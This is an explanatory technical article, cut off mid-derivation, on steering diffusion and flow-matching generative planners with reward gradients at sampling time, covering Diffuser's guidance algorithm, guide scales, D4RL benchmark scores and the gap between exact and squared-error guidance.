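# Steering generative planners with reward gradients at sampling time

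## What is a generative planner, and what does it mean to steer one?

A generative planner is a generative model, usually a diffusion model, trained on recorded behaviour to produce whole plans for a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body. A plan is a sequence of future states, or of states and actions. Without steering, the model produces plans that resemble the recordings. Steering changes the plans without retraining the model, typically by adding the gradient of a reward, or of a penalty for breaking a constraint, while the model is generating a plan. An engineer can train one model on walking or driving data and later steer it towards higher speed, a new goal or more distance from obstacles.

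### Why optimising against a learned model goes wrong

The older approach is trajectory optimisation. A system in state s_t that takes action a_t moves to s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), and an optimiser searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, J = Σ r(s_t, a_t). Engineers can sometimes derive f from physics. Otherwise, they train a neural network on recorded transitions to predict the next state, and use it in place of f. The optimiser can then choose a bad plan whose predicted reward is high only because the network predicted the wrong states.

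Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, compared optimising actions through a learned model to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an input until a trained network gives the output they want. They trained a network on data from a simulated chemical reactor and used it to optimise the settings of three valves, aiming to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol/h. The optimised settings changed erratically, the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction, and its pressure exceeded the 300 kPa limit. A better optimiser can make the problem worse. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the gradient-based optimiser Adam failed completely, while the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences and resamples around the best, still earned an average return of 10,955. Neither optimiser exploited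 model errors on a cart balancing a pole, where there is little to control.

The problem persists in current systems. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied world models that predict the future in the feature space of an image encoder. On a task of steering through a door in a wall, plans from the cross-entropy method succeeded 56% of the time after 11 search iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Such failures were less frequent in the other six combinations, at 8% or less.

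One remedy is to repair the model, as *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does by training it on small perturbations chosen to maximise its prediction error. Boney and colleagues instead changed the objective to J + α log p(τ), where p(τ) is the probability of a trajectory under past experience, which penalises unfamiliar plans. A network trained to remove noise from past trajectories supplied the gradient of log p. With this term, Adam went from complete failure to an average return of 12,796. The cross-entropy method rose to 12,967, a gain smaller than the reported spread of about 3,000.

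Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, went further by dropping the separate dynamics model. Their system, Diffuser, is a diffusion model of entire trajectories, and sampling from it is almost the same as planning with it. When they used Diffuser as the dynamics model in a conventional optimiser, the combination did no better than random. They concluded that Diffuser's strength came from joining model and planner rather than from more accurate prediction.

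### How a diffusion model produces a plan

Diffuser represents a plan τ as a two-dimensional array in which each column holds the state and action at one planning step. The network fills in all columns together because the right first move depends on where the plan has to end. Within one pass, each column depends only on its neighbours in time, which keeps nearby steps consistent, and repeated passes extend that consistency across the whole plan. After training only on straight-line paths, Diffuser could join two of them into a V-shaped path that was not in its training data.

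Some generative planners don't generate actions. In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) built the Decision Diffuser, which generates only states. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, infers the action that leads from one state to the next. They left actions out of the generative model because actions such as joint torques vary quickly and are harder to model than states.

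Training starts by spoiling good plans. The forward noising process mixes a recorded plan τ⁰ with Gaussian noise ε:

τⁱ = aᵢ τ⁰ + σᵢ ε

The index i counts noise levels from 0 to N. In a common schedule aᵢ² + σᵢ² = 1, so the plan fades as the noise grows, until at level N almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives τⁱ and i and learns to predict ε by least squares. Many different plans could have produced the same noisy array, so the best it can do is predict the average noise, and two useful quantities follow from that average. One is the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy plans, which points towards more probable arrays:

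sᵢ(τⁱ) = ∇ log pᵢ(τⁱ) = −E[ε | τⁱ] / σᵢ

The other is the clean estimate, the model's average guess of the noise-free plan. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives it from the score through a result known as Tweedie's identity:

E[τ⁰ | τⁱ] = (τⁱ + σᵢ² sᵢ(τⁱ)) / aᵢ

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) observes that when aᵢ = 1, this is a single gradient ascent step of size σᵢ² on the log-density of the noisy data.

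The average of good plans can be a bad plan. Suppose half the recordings pass a pillar one metre to the left and half pass it one metre to the right. For a noisy sideways position x, the clean estimate is tanh(aᵢx/σᵢ²) metres. At x = 0, this estimate runs into the pillar, although no recording does. The estimate approaches a recorded route only as the noise falls and x settles on one side. Many steering methods evaluate the reward on this kind of estimate.

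Generation uses a learned reverse process to undo the noising. The sampler draws pure noise τᴺ and then, for i = N down to 1, draws τⁱ⁻¹ from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network's output and whose covariance Σⁱ the designer fixes in advance. Lu shows that this process has two versions in continuous time. One injects fresh noise throughout, and the other, the probability-flow equation, moves each sample deterministically. With an exact score, both give the same distribution at every noise level. Real samplers use a learned score and a finite number of steps, so they only approximate that distribution, even without steering.

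The subscript t marks planning time, which runs along the columns of the array from the present to the end of the plan. The superscript i marks the denoising step, which runs through successive versions of the whole array. For its locomotion tasks, Diffuser plans 32 time steps ahead and takes 20 denoising steps. It denoises all 32 columns together, so after ten steps every column is partly denoised. A reward evaluated in the middle of sampling therefore acts on a noisy version of the complete plan. Once the plan is fully denoised, a controller may carry it out from start to finish, or execute only the first action, observe the new state and plan again.

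### The distribution that steering aims at

The unsteered model defines the prior, p(τ). Janner and colleagues describe steering as sampling from a perturbed version of it:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) h(τ)

The function h can encode a goal to reach, observations the plan must agree with, or a reward. The prior represents what the system can do and h specifies the task, so one trained model can serve many tasks.

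For rewards, a reading known as control as inference supplies the form of h. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the framework, which treats acting well as evidence to condition on. Attach to each planning step a yes-or-no variable O_t, standing for "this step was optimal", with probability exp(r(s_t, a_t)) of being yes. The probability that all steps are optimal is the product of these terms, which is the exponential of the total reward. Conditioning on it gives h(τ) = exp(J(τ)). (A probability cannot exceed one, so the rewards must not be positive; for plans of fixed length one can subtract a constant from every reward and leave the distribution unchanged.) Adding a guide scale α to set the strength of the steering gives the tilted distribution:

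p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) exp(αJ(τ))

Suppose a prior contains only two plans, a habitual one with probability 0.99 and J = 0, and a rare one with probability 0.01 and J = 5. At α = 1, the rare plan's weight becomes 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48, against 0.99 for the habitual plan, so steering picks the rare plan about 60% of the time. At α = 2, it picks the rare plan more than 99% of the time. A plan with prior probability zero stays at zero however large α is. This helps protect against plans that exploit errors in the model, a protection that plain trajectory optimisation lacks, but it is only as good as the learned prior. If the network wrongly gives an impossible plan some probability, a high enough reward will make steering favour that plan.

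The logarithm of the tilted distribution is log p(τ) + αJ(τ), up to a constant. Boney and colleagues added the same two terms, though here the weight is on the reward. They searched for the single best plan, whereas a correct sampler returns each of two equally good routes half the time.

Levine finds the inference reading exact when the dynamics are deterministic, but when they are stochastic, the equivalence is to variational inference, which is approximate. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) notes that the inference covers the agent's future observations as well as its actions. A planner that samples future states can therefore give more weight to a plan in which a gamble succeeds, even though no action can ensure that it will.

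### Four ways to steer

Gradient guidance adds the gradient of a guide function J, multiplied by the guide scale, to each denoising step. It is called classifier guidance when the guide is a network trained on noisy samples. In Diffuser, that network is a return predictor, which estimates a plan's total reward.

At every denoising step, inpainting overwrites chosen entries of the array, such as the first state or the goal, with their required values, and the model fills in the rest. In the notation above, h is then an infinitely sharp spike at the required values. Diffuser needs inpainting even when it maximises reward, since every plan must begin at the current state.

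Classifier-free guidance steers by a condition y, such as a desired return, that the model learned to accept during training. The network predicts the noise once with the condition and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by a factor ω:

ε̂ = ε(τⁱ, ∅) + ω [ε(τⁱ, y) − ε(τⁱ, ∅)]

Ajay and colleagues preferred to condition the planner during training because they then didn't need a separate estimate of future reward. The drawback is that the designer has to choose the kind of condition before training, whereas the designer can add a guide function afterward.

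Best-of-N selection samples N plans without steering, scores each finished plan with a function called a critic, and executes the plan with the highest score. It needs no gradient, but because it never alters a plan, it can only choose among the N plans it sampled from the prior.

Planners built on flow matching, a relative of diffusion, can be steered in a similar way. A flow-matching model learns a velocity that carries noise to data, and Lu lists it among the methods that, like diffusion, are described in terms of probability paths and denoisers. In the probability-flow equation, the velocity contains the score multiplied by a known factor, so adding a gradient to the score also adds that gradient, scaled by the same factor, to the velocity.

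### Offline reinforcement learning and the D4RL tasks

Most of the evidence on generative planners comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn to earn reward from a fixed set of recordings, without trying actions itself. A persistent difficulty is distribution shift. A policy that improves on the recorded behavior drifts into situations the recordings do not cover, where its estimates are unreliable. Ajay and colleagues argue that their planner avoids this risk because generative training fits the data. This argument is strongest for an unsteered model, because a guide is meant to pull samples away from the distribution the model learned.

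The usual benchmark is D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets, each paired with a simulator for testing and typically containing a million steps. Four groups of its tasks recur in work on generative planners.

| Task | What the agent does | Where the data come from | What a score of 100 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Moves a ball to a fixed goal in a maze | A hand-designed controller travelling between random goals | The return of that controller |
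| AntMaze | Walks a four-legged robot to a goal, with reward only on arrival | A trained walking policy following waypoints | An estimate of the maximum possible |
| Locomotion (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d) | Controls a simulated running or hopping body | Policies at various stages of training | The return of a trained reinforcement-learning agent |
| Kitchen | Uses a robot arm on a microwave, a kettle and other objects | Human demonstrations | An estimate of the maximum possible |

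The maze tasks test stitching. The recordings follow routes between other places, and the agent has to join pieces of them into a route that nobody recorded. The locomotion datasets vary in quality: "medium" holds data from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" holds all the data collected while training that policy to that level, and "medium-expert" is an equal mixture of expert and poorer behaviour. In Kitchen, the "complete" recordings perform the whole task in order, some of the "partial" recordings solve it, and none of the "mixed" ones do. These definitions follow Fu and colleagues, who created the benchmark. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) swaps the descriptions of "partial" and "mixed".

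Scores are normalised returns:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

An agent acting at random scores 0. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two reference returns on HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135, so a score of 50 means a return of about 5,927. On AntMaze they are 0 and 1, so the score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. Diffuser scores above 100 on Maze2D, which means that it beat the hand-designed controller, though an even faster route may exist. The score measures only return, so a planner that scores well may have broken a constraint that the reward didn't penalise.

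Scores from different papers can be hard to compare for two reasons. First, Fu and colleagues warn that tuning a method's settings in the test simulator makes its results look better than a truly offline user could expect, and the guide scale is one such setting. Second, papers may use different versions of the benchmark. Younis and colleagues describe D4RL as still the default, but its datasets depend on simulator versions that nobody maintains. They regenerated its tasks on current software and built a new locomotion collection with stronger experts, whose return on Walker2d is 1.49 times that of D4RL's experts. A score of 100 on the new Walker2d data therefore means a considerably higher return than a published D4RL score of 100. The new maze scores can't be compared with published Maze2D results because they use changing goals and different reference returns.

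## How does a reward gradient change a plan while it is being sampled?

At each denoising step, the sampler draws the next version of the plan from a Gaussian. A reward gradient moves the centre of that Gaussian towards plans that score higher and leaves its width alone. Janner and colleagues set out the procedure for Diffuser as Algorithm 1. It needs a trained diffusion model, a guide function J, a guide scale α and the covariances Σⁱ, and it runs as follows:

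1. Observe the current state s and fill the whole plan τᴺ with Gaussian noise.
2. Pass the noisy plan τⁱ through the network and compute μ, the mean of the next, slightly less noisy plan.
3. Compute the gradient ∇J(μ), which gives the direction of change in the plan's states and actions that raises J fastest, and move the mean to μ + αΣⁱ∇J(μ).
4. Draw τⁱ⁻¹ from a Gaussian with this new mean and the old covariance Σⁱ.
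5. Overwrite the first state of τⁱ⁻¹ with s.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise levels remain.
7. Execute the first action of the finished plan, then start again from step 1 in the new state.

Without the shift in step 3, this is unsteered planning from the current state. The loop is slow because each action requires a full round of denoising. Janner and colleagues sped it up by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising that, instead of starting from pure noise. On Walker2d, this gave almost the same performance with a tenth of the usual denoising steps.

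### Where the shift comes from

The formula in step 3 follows from tilting a single denoising step. *Planning with Diffusion* took it from earlier work on images, and *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) gives the derivation in full. Write x for the next version of the plan. The unsteered sampler draws x from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The steered sampler should draw it from that Gaussian multiplied by exp(αJ(x)), whose logarithm is, up to a constant,

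−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + αJ(x)

This is generally not the logarithm of a Gaussian, so the sampler cannot easily draw from it. If J is smooth, however, a straight line approximates it well near μ:

J(x) ≈ J(μ) + (x − μ)ᵀ g, where g = ∇J(μ)

Substituting this line and completing the square gives

−½ (x − μ − αΣg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ − αΣg) + constant

The result is still Gaussian, with the same covariance and a mean shifted by αΣg. The approximation requires J to be nearly linear over the distance the noise typically covers. Using more denoising steps reduces the error because each step adds less noise, but some error remains with any finite number of steps.

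The covariance Σ scales the shift, so the guide can only affect choices that the sampler has not yet made. When Σ is large, many next versions of the plan are plausible and the guide can make some of them more likely, but it has almost no effect when Σ is close to zero.

### How large the shift is

Suppose one number in the plan, such as the forward speed at one time step, has a variance of 0.04, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the gradient is 5. With α = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.02, a tenth of a standard deviation. The steered sampler then draws nearly the same values as before, shifted slightly towards higher reward. With α = 10, the shift is 2.0, or ten standard deviations. The unsteered sampler would almost never draw such a value, and at the next step the network may receive an array unlike any it was trained on.

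The gradient's small shifts add up over sampling steps. If the gradient and variance stayed the same for 20 steps and the network didn't change the shifts, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations per step would add up to 2 standard deviations. Independent noise partly cancels, so over the same 20 steps it would spread the plan by √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations.

The variance falls as sampling proceeds. *Source code for ding.model.template.diffusion*, from the open-source reinforcement-learning library DI-engine, includes the variance formula for a Diffuser-style planner. With 20 steps on the cosine noise schedule that Diffuser uses, the formula gives a variance of about 1 at the first denoising step, 0.12 halfway through, 0.04 with five steps left and practically zero at the last. A gradient of a given size therefore moves the plan furthest while the plan is still mostly noise.

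Multiplying the reward by a constant c multiplies its gradient by c, so it has the same effect as multiplying the guide scale α by c. For example, rewarding speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second effectively raises the guide scale a hundredfold, which is the difference between the two shifts above.

### Choosing the guide scale

Control as inference implies a scale of α = 1, but Janner and colleagues used 0.1 for all tasks except hopper-medium-expert, where they used 0.0001. They could also use shorter plans in many tasks if they lowered α, for example to 0.001 for four-step plans on HalfCheetah. Diffuser takes 100 denoising steps on block stacking and 20 on locomotion.

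In image generation, by contrast, the gradient had to be scaled up. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* guided sampling with a classifier that recognises the wanted kind of object. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images around a 50% probability of showing the right object, but to a human eye they did not show it. Scaling the gradient up raised that probability to nearly 100% and made the images match. At a scale of 10, precision (how realistic the images are) rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall (how varied they are) fell from 0.65 to 0.44. A planner with a high guide scale will probably lose variety in the same way, because the tilted distribution concentrates on fewer plans.

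The exception for hopper-medium-expert makes published scales harder to reuse. The three Hopper datasets share the same simulated body and reward, yet this one needed a scale a thousand times smaller. The right scale must therefore also depend on the recordings used to train the planner and the return predictor. In the HalfCheetah example, it depends on the length of the plan too.

For a new task, an engineer should expect to search over several orders of magnitude for the guidance scale α, normally using trials that a truly offline user cannot run. For vehicle trajectories, *Optimizing Diffusion Models for Joint Trajectory Prediction and Controllable Generation* (2024) reports that small guidance steps have little effect and large ones make the process unstable. Without any trials and with little extra compute, the sampler can log the shift divided by the noise's standard deviation σ, which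 equals ασ|g|. If this ratio stays far below 0.01, the guide is probably having little effect, and if it reaches several units, the guide is overriding the model. A moderate ratio doesn't show that the plans are good, but checking it narrows the search.

### Training a return predictor on noisy plans

In step 3, the guide scores μ, which is still noisy for most of the sampling process. A network trained only on clean plans may give meaningless scores for noisy ones, so Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser's return predictor on noisy plans. DI-engine's code shows the usual method. It takes a recorded plan whose total reward is known, adds a randomly chosen level of noise and restores the true first state. It then trains the network by least squares to predict the clean plan's reward from the noisy plan and the noise level.

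As with the denoiser, the best possible answer is an average, in this case the average reward of all the clean plans that could lie behind the noisy one. This average can have a useful slope even where the reward itself is flat. In the earlier pillar example, suppose the reward is 1 for passing on the left and 0 for passing on the right. A small sideways change to a clean plan doesn't alter this reward, so its gradient is zero on both routes. For a noisy position x, measured to the right, the ideal predictor outputs the probability that the clean plan goes left:

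½ (1 − tanh(aᵢx/σᵢ²))

At x = 0, the slope is −0.05 when the plan is almost pure noise (aᵢ = 0.1) and −1.11 when it is much cleaner (aᵢ = 0.8, σᵢ = 0.6). The predictor therefore pulls the plan weakly to the left at first and strongly later, while the plan can still go left or right.

Diffuser's return predictor is built like the first half of the denoising network, with a final layer that outputs a single number, and is trained on the same recordings as the planner. It discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.997 per time step, though Janner and colleagues found that the exact value mattered little above 0.99. A new reward needs a new predictor. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) distinguishes this approach from plain gradient guidance, which uses one fixed formula, such as the distance to a goal, at every noise level. The formula needs no training, but it isn't adapted to noisy input,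 so the point at which the sampler evaluates it matters more.

### Where the sampler takes the gradient

Algorithm 1 takes the reward gradient at the mean μ. DI-engine's code takes it at the noisy plan τⁱ, shifts that plan, and only then computes the mean, so the denoising network receives the shifted plan and may undo part of the change. The code can also repeat the shift within one denoising step. Hugging Face's version of Diffuser shifts twice per step by default, "to match the original implementation". An engineer who copies α = 0.1 into code that shifts once, as DI-engine's does by default, will steer the plan roughly half as strongly as Hugging Face's version does. When DI-engine's planner generates several plans at once, it also sorts them by predicted reward and executes the first action of the best one, so its results can reflect selection as well as gradient guidance.

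Both the mean and the noisy plan cause trouble for handwritten guides. A noisy path can jump back and forth through a wall, and its collision penalty then has little to do with the path that the sampler will eventually produce. Rempe, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Trace and Pace*, therefore evaluated the guide on the clean estimate. Their model generates paths for simulated pedestrians, with guides for reaching waypoints, avoiding collisions and walking in groups. At each step, the network predicts the clean path τ̂, the guide changes it to

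τ̂ + αΣⁱ ∇J(τ̂)

with the gradient taken with respect to the noisy path τⁱ, and the sampler computes the next mean as if the network had predicted the changed path. *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning* (2026) also moved to the clean estimate for a seven-jointed robot arm, on the grounds that noise makes cost estimates unreliable.

Taking the gradient with respect to τⁱ means differentiating through the denoising network, which requires a backward pass at every step. By the chain rule, the sampler multiplies the guide's gradient by the derivative of τ̂ with respect to τⁱ, which measures how much the clean estimate changes when the noisy plan changes. In the pillar example with aᵢ = 0.8 and σᵢ = 0.6, this derivative is 2.22 at x = 0, where the plan has not settled on a route, and 0.24 at x = 0.8, where it has nearly settled on the right-hand one. A reward for moving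 a little further sideways therefore has about one-ninth as much effect at x = 0.8, which helps keep the plan near a recorded route. A sampler that skips the backward pass omits this factor and applies the same push at both points.

*ReGuide* (2026) compared applying a guide to the clean estimate with applying it to the noisy sample, for a robot policy that generates sequences of actions. The guide includes a dynamics model trained only on clean actions. Across 2,000 trials per setting on a task called Transport, guidance on the clean estimate did better on average. The result supports giving a guide the kind of input its model was trained on, but it doesn't show whether the backward pass through the denoiser is worth the extra computation.

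Early in sampling, the clean estimate can run into the pillar, so a collision penalty would react to a crash that no finished plan contains. Some planners therefore wait until the estimate is more reliable before applying guidance. The driving planner in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) applies it only at low noise levels. It uses 20 denoising steps, where earlier work used 10, to allow more corrections. Its guides act on the car's positions rather than on speed or acceleration because this gives steadier gradients.

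### Fixing states by inpainting

Step 5 of Algorithm 1 is inpainting, in which the sampler overwrites the chosen entries with their required values. At the next sampling step, the network takes these values as input and adjusts the neighbouring columns to fit them. Repeated steps carry the adjustment further along the plan. DI-engine also restores the fixed entries during training, after adding noise to the rest, so its network learns to complete a noisy plan around a known state.

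In a reward-guided planner, inpainting also keeps the guide from changing the starting state. A return predictor may well give a higher score to a plan that starts closer to the goal, and its gradient would then move the first state toward the goal. DI-engine therefore overwrites the fixed entries after each guidance shift and after each denoising step.

For the maze tasks, Janner and colleagues used inpainting alone, with the start in the first column and the goal in the last. Diffuser averaged 119.5 on the standard mazes and 129.4 when the goal changed in every episode. IQL, a standard offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell from 47.0 to 16.9, even though the researchers had adapted it to accept different goals.

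Inpainting has no guide scale to tune, and the chosen entries always end up with exactly the required values. But it can only fix particular entries at particular times, so an engineer who puts the goal in the last column has to decide in advance how many steps the plan should take. Diffuser used between 128 and 384, depending on the maze. A speed limit, or a requirement to pass a checkpoint at some point in the plan, needs a guide function. Fixing two states also doesn't ensure that the system can get from one to the other, which still depends on the network.

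### Guidance in flow-matching planners

In a flow-matching planner, guidance adds a second velocity g to the learned velocity v. With u as the flow time, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished plan, the plan moves according to

dτ/du = v(τ, u) + g(τ, u)

If the flow starts from Gaussian noise and training pairs noise with plans at random, the planner is equivalent to a diffusion model and can use the same guidance. In *On the Guidance of Flow Matching*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived g for a wider class of flows, including some that start from other distributions. At a partly formed plan τ, the learned velocity is an average over the finished plans τ could become. Exact guidance recomputes this average after giving each finished plan an extra weight of exp(αJ), and g is the difference between the two averages.

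Computing the new average exactly is impractical, so Feng and colleagues approximated J by a straight line around the clean estimate τ̂ = τ + (1 − u)v. For the common schedule in which the plan moves in a straight line from noise to data, this gives

g ≈ α C ∇J(τ̂) / (1 − u)

where C is the covariance of the finished plans that τ could become. As in Diffuser, the guide's gradient is multiplied by a covariance. Here it measures how undecided the finished plan still is, whereas Diffuser's Σⁱ is the noise that the sampler adds in one step.

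The method that needs the least computation replaces C with a number that the designer sets by hand and usually lowers over time. A second method computes C from the derivative of τ̂ with respect to τ, which requires a backward pass through the network. Feng and colleagues also tested two other methods: one uses no gradients and estimates the weighted average from many sampled plans, and the other trains a separate network to output g. They ran each method on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets with two kinds of flow, one trained on random pairs of noise and plans and one that uses optimal transport to match each plan with nearby noise.

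| Source of the guidance | Average score, random pairs | Average score, optimal-transport pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| Gradient, with C set by hand | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| Gradient, with a backward pass through the network | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Weighted average of sampled plans | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Separately trained guidance network | 72.2 | 67.4 |

Guidance accounts for a large part of these scores, since the unguided planners average about 55. The backward pass adds about 8 points to gradient guidance, matching Diffuser's 77.5. The strong result for sampled plans may not carry over to harder problems, because the same method did poorly on image restoration, where an accurate average would have needed an impractical number of samples.

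Other flow methods build the reward into training. *FlowQ* (Alles, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned estimate of future reward, Q, to train a policy that generates actions without guidance at sampling time. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that FlowQ approximates Q as linear around the mean of the noisy data, which gives a Gaussian with a shifted mean, as in Diffuser. *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives high-reward examples more weight in the training objective. Both methods avoid computing gradients at sampling time, but changing the reward requires retraining the policy.

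## Does guided sampling draw from the distribution it aims at?

Guided sampling generally doesn't draw from the distribution it aims at, because a sampler that follows Algorithm 1 makes two approximations. It treats the reward as linear over the width of one denoising step, and the resulting error shrinks as the steps get smaller. It also scores noisy plans with a return predictor trained by squared error, which causes an error that more denoising steps don't remove.

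*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) shows in a lemma that, among distributions with a given average reward, the tilted distribution departs least from the prior. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A sampler that draws from some other distribution therefore earns less average reward than it could have for the same departure from recorded behaviour.

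### The exact guide at a noisy plan

To find the right guide, take finished plans from the tilted distribution and add noise to them. The density of the resulting noisy plans is

p̃ᵢ(τⁱ) = (1/Z) ∫ q(τⁱ | τ⁰) p(τ⁰) exp(αJ(τ⁰)) dτ⁰

where q is the forward noising process and Z is a constant that makes the total probability one. By Bayes' rule, q(τⁱ | τ⁰) p(τ⁰) equals pᵢ(τⁱ) p(τ⁰ | τⁱ), and pᵢ(τⁱ) doesn't depend on τ⁰, so it can move outside the integral:

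p̃ᵢ(τⁱ) = pᵢ(τⁱ) E[exp(αJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ] / Z

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

∇ log p̃ᵢ(τⁱ) = sᵢ(τⁱ) + ∇Gᵢ(τⁱ), where Gᵢ(τⁱ) = log E[exp(αJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ]

The exact guide, Gᵢ, is the logarithm of the average of exp(αJ) over all the clean plans that the noisy plan could have come from. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and showed that the energy guides in use at the time were not exact. At the highest noise level, Gᵢ is almost constant, so the steered sampler can start from the same pure noise as the unsteered one.

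*Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) repeats the derivation for planners, but its Equation 11 subtracts the guide's gradient instead of adding it. The minus sign is correct in Lu and colleagues' version because it uses an energy, which is low for good samples. Lee and Choi's algorithm adds the gradient, so the error affects only the printed equation.

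In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) proved that, under mild smoothness conditions, exactly one added term turns one diffusion model's denoising process into another's. With exact scores, this term is the gradient of some function. Trained networks have errors, so the difference between two of them may not be the gradient of any function. In that case, Nuti and colleagues look for the closest gradient.

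### What a return predictor learns instead

In image generation, a perfect classifier outputs the probability that a noisy image shows the wanted object, averaged over the clean images that could lie behind it. The sampler uses the logarithm of this probability, so classifier guidance is exact in the ideal case. Diffuser's return predictor is trained by squared error, so it ideally outputs the average reward, E[J(τ⁰) | τⁱ]. The sampler multiplies the gradient of this average by α, without the exponential and logarithm that exact guidance requires.

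Suppose a noisy plan can become either a finished plan with J = 3 or one with J = 0, and let w be the probability of the better outcome. At α = 1, the exact guide is log(1 − w + we³) and the squared-error guide is 3w. Both rise from 0 to 3 as w goes from 0 to 1, but their slopes differ:

| Probability w of the better outcome | Slope of the exact guide | Slope of the squared-error guide |
|---|---|---|
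| 0.1 | 6.56 | 3 |
| 0.28 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 3 |

The push on the plan is this slope multiplied by ∇w, and ∇w is the same for both guides. When the better outcome is unlikely at first, the squared-error guide pushes less than half as hard as it should while the outcome is still undecided. By the time w reaches 0.9, it pushes almost three times as hard as it should.

Lee and Choi note that, by Jensen's inequality, E[J] never exceeds log E[exp J]. (Lu and colleagues write the inequality in terms of energies and get its direction wrong.) Even so, the squared-error guide can push too strongly. At w = 0.9 its value is too low, 2.70 instead of 2.90, but its slope is too steep.

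### How often the sampler then picks the better plan

For two outcomes, the effect on the finished plans has a simple formula, assuming an exact score, a perfect return predictor and a sampler that injects fresh noise in very small steps. Without guidance, w moves up and down at random with no overall trend, and it ends at 0 or 1. A guide G(w) adds an upward push equal to its slope times the variance of that random movement. The probability of ending at 1 after starting at w₀ is then

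∫₀^w₀ exp(−2G(w)) dw / ∫₀¹ exp(−2G(w)) dw

Putting in the exact guide returns the tilted probability, w₀e³ / (1 − w₀ + w₀e³). Putting in 3w gives (1 − exp(−6w₀)) / (1 − exp(−6)), which is a different number in most cases:

| Probability of the better plan under the prior | Under the tilted distribution | With the squared-error guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.9% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 69.1% | 45.2% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
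| 90% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The final proportions agree at 50% only because that case is symmetric; the denoising processes still differ. The errors are largest for plans that are rare in the recordings but highly rewarded, which are often the plans an engineer most hopes to find by steering. In the earlier example of a rare plan with probability 0.01 and J = 5, a sampler with a squared-error guide picks that plan 9.5% of the time at α = 1 and 18% of the time at α = 2. Under the target distribution, those figures would be about 60% and more than 99%.

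Raising the guide scale can compensate, but the right correction depends on the prior. To match the tilted probabilities in the table, an engineer would have to triple the scale when the better plan has a prior probability of 1%, nearly double it at 10% and keep it unchanged at 50%. A planner that replans after every action encounters all of these cases in one run, with a single fixed scale. This may partly explain why published scales transfer poorly between datasets.

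The error is small when the steering is gentle. Expanding the exact guide in powers of α gives

Gᵢ = α E[J] + ½ α² Var[J] + …

with the mean and variance taken over the clean plans behind the noisy one. The squared-error guide keeps only the first term. In the two-outcome example with α = 0.1, the exact slope is 0.34 at w = 0.1 and 0.27 at w = 0.9, against a constant 0.30. Diffuser's usual scale of 0.1 is no guarantee of accuracy, however, because what counts is the spread of αJ. If the possible plans differ in total reward by 30 instead of 3, the errors at α = 0.1 are as large as those in the tables.

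### Does the gap grow with the size of the plan?

Lee and Choi argue that the problem gets worse for long plans and high-dimensional states. Their Proposition 3.2 concerns the guidance gap, the length of the difference between the exact gradient and the squared-error gradient. With α = 1 and d the number of entries in the plan, the proposition states that for any reward that isn't constant, some noisy plan τⁱ has

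‖∇ log E[exp J] − ∇E[J]‖ ≥ c√d / σᵢ

where c is positive and doesn't depend on d.

As printed, the proposition is false. A Gaussian prior with a linear reward J(τ⁰) = b·τ⁰ is a counterexample. Given a noisy plan τⁱ, the clean plan τ⁰ is Gaussian, with a mean m that depends on τⁱ and a covariance C that doesn't. The squared-error guide is b·m and the exact guide is b·m + ½bᵀCb. These differ by a constant, so the gap between their gradients is zero at every noisy plan, in any number of dimensions.

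The proof in their Appendix A treats the clean plan as Gaussian noise around τⁱ/aᵢ, which amounts to a flat prior that ignores the recordings. The linear reward gives a zero gap in this setting too. The proof writes the gap as ‖E[δε]‖/σᵢ, where ε is the noise and

δ = exp(J) / E[exp J] − J

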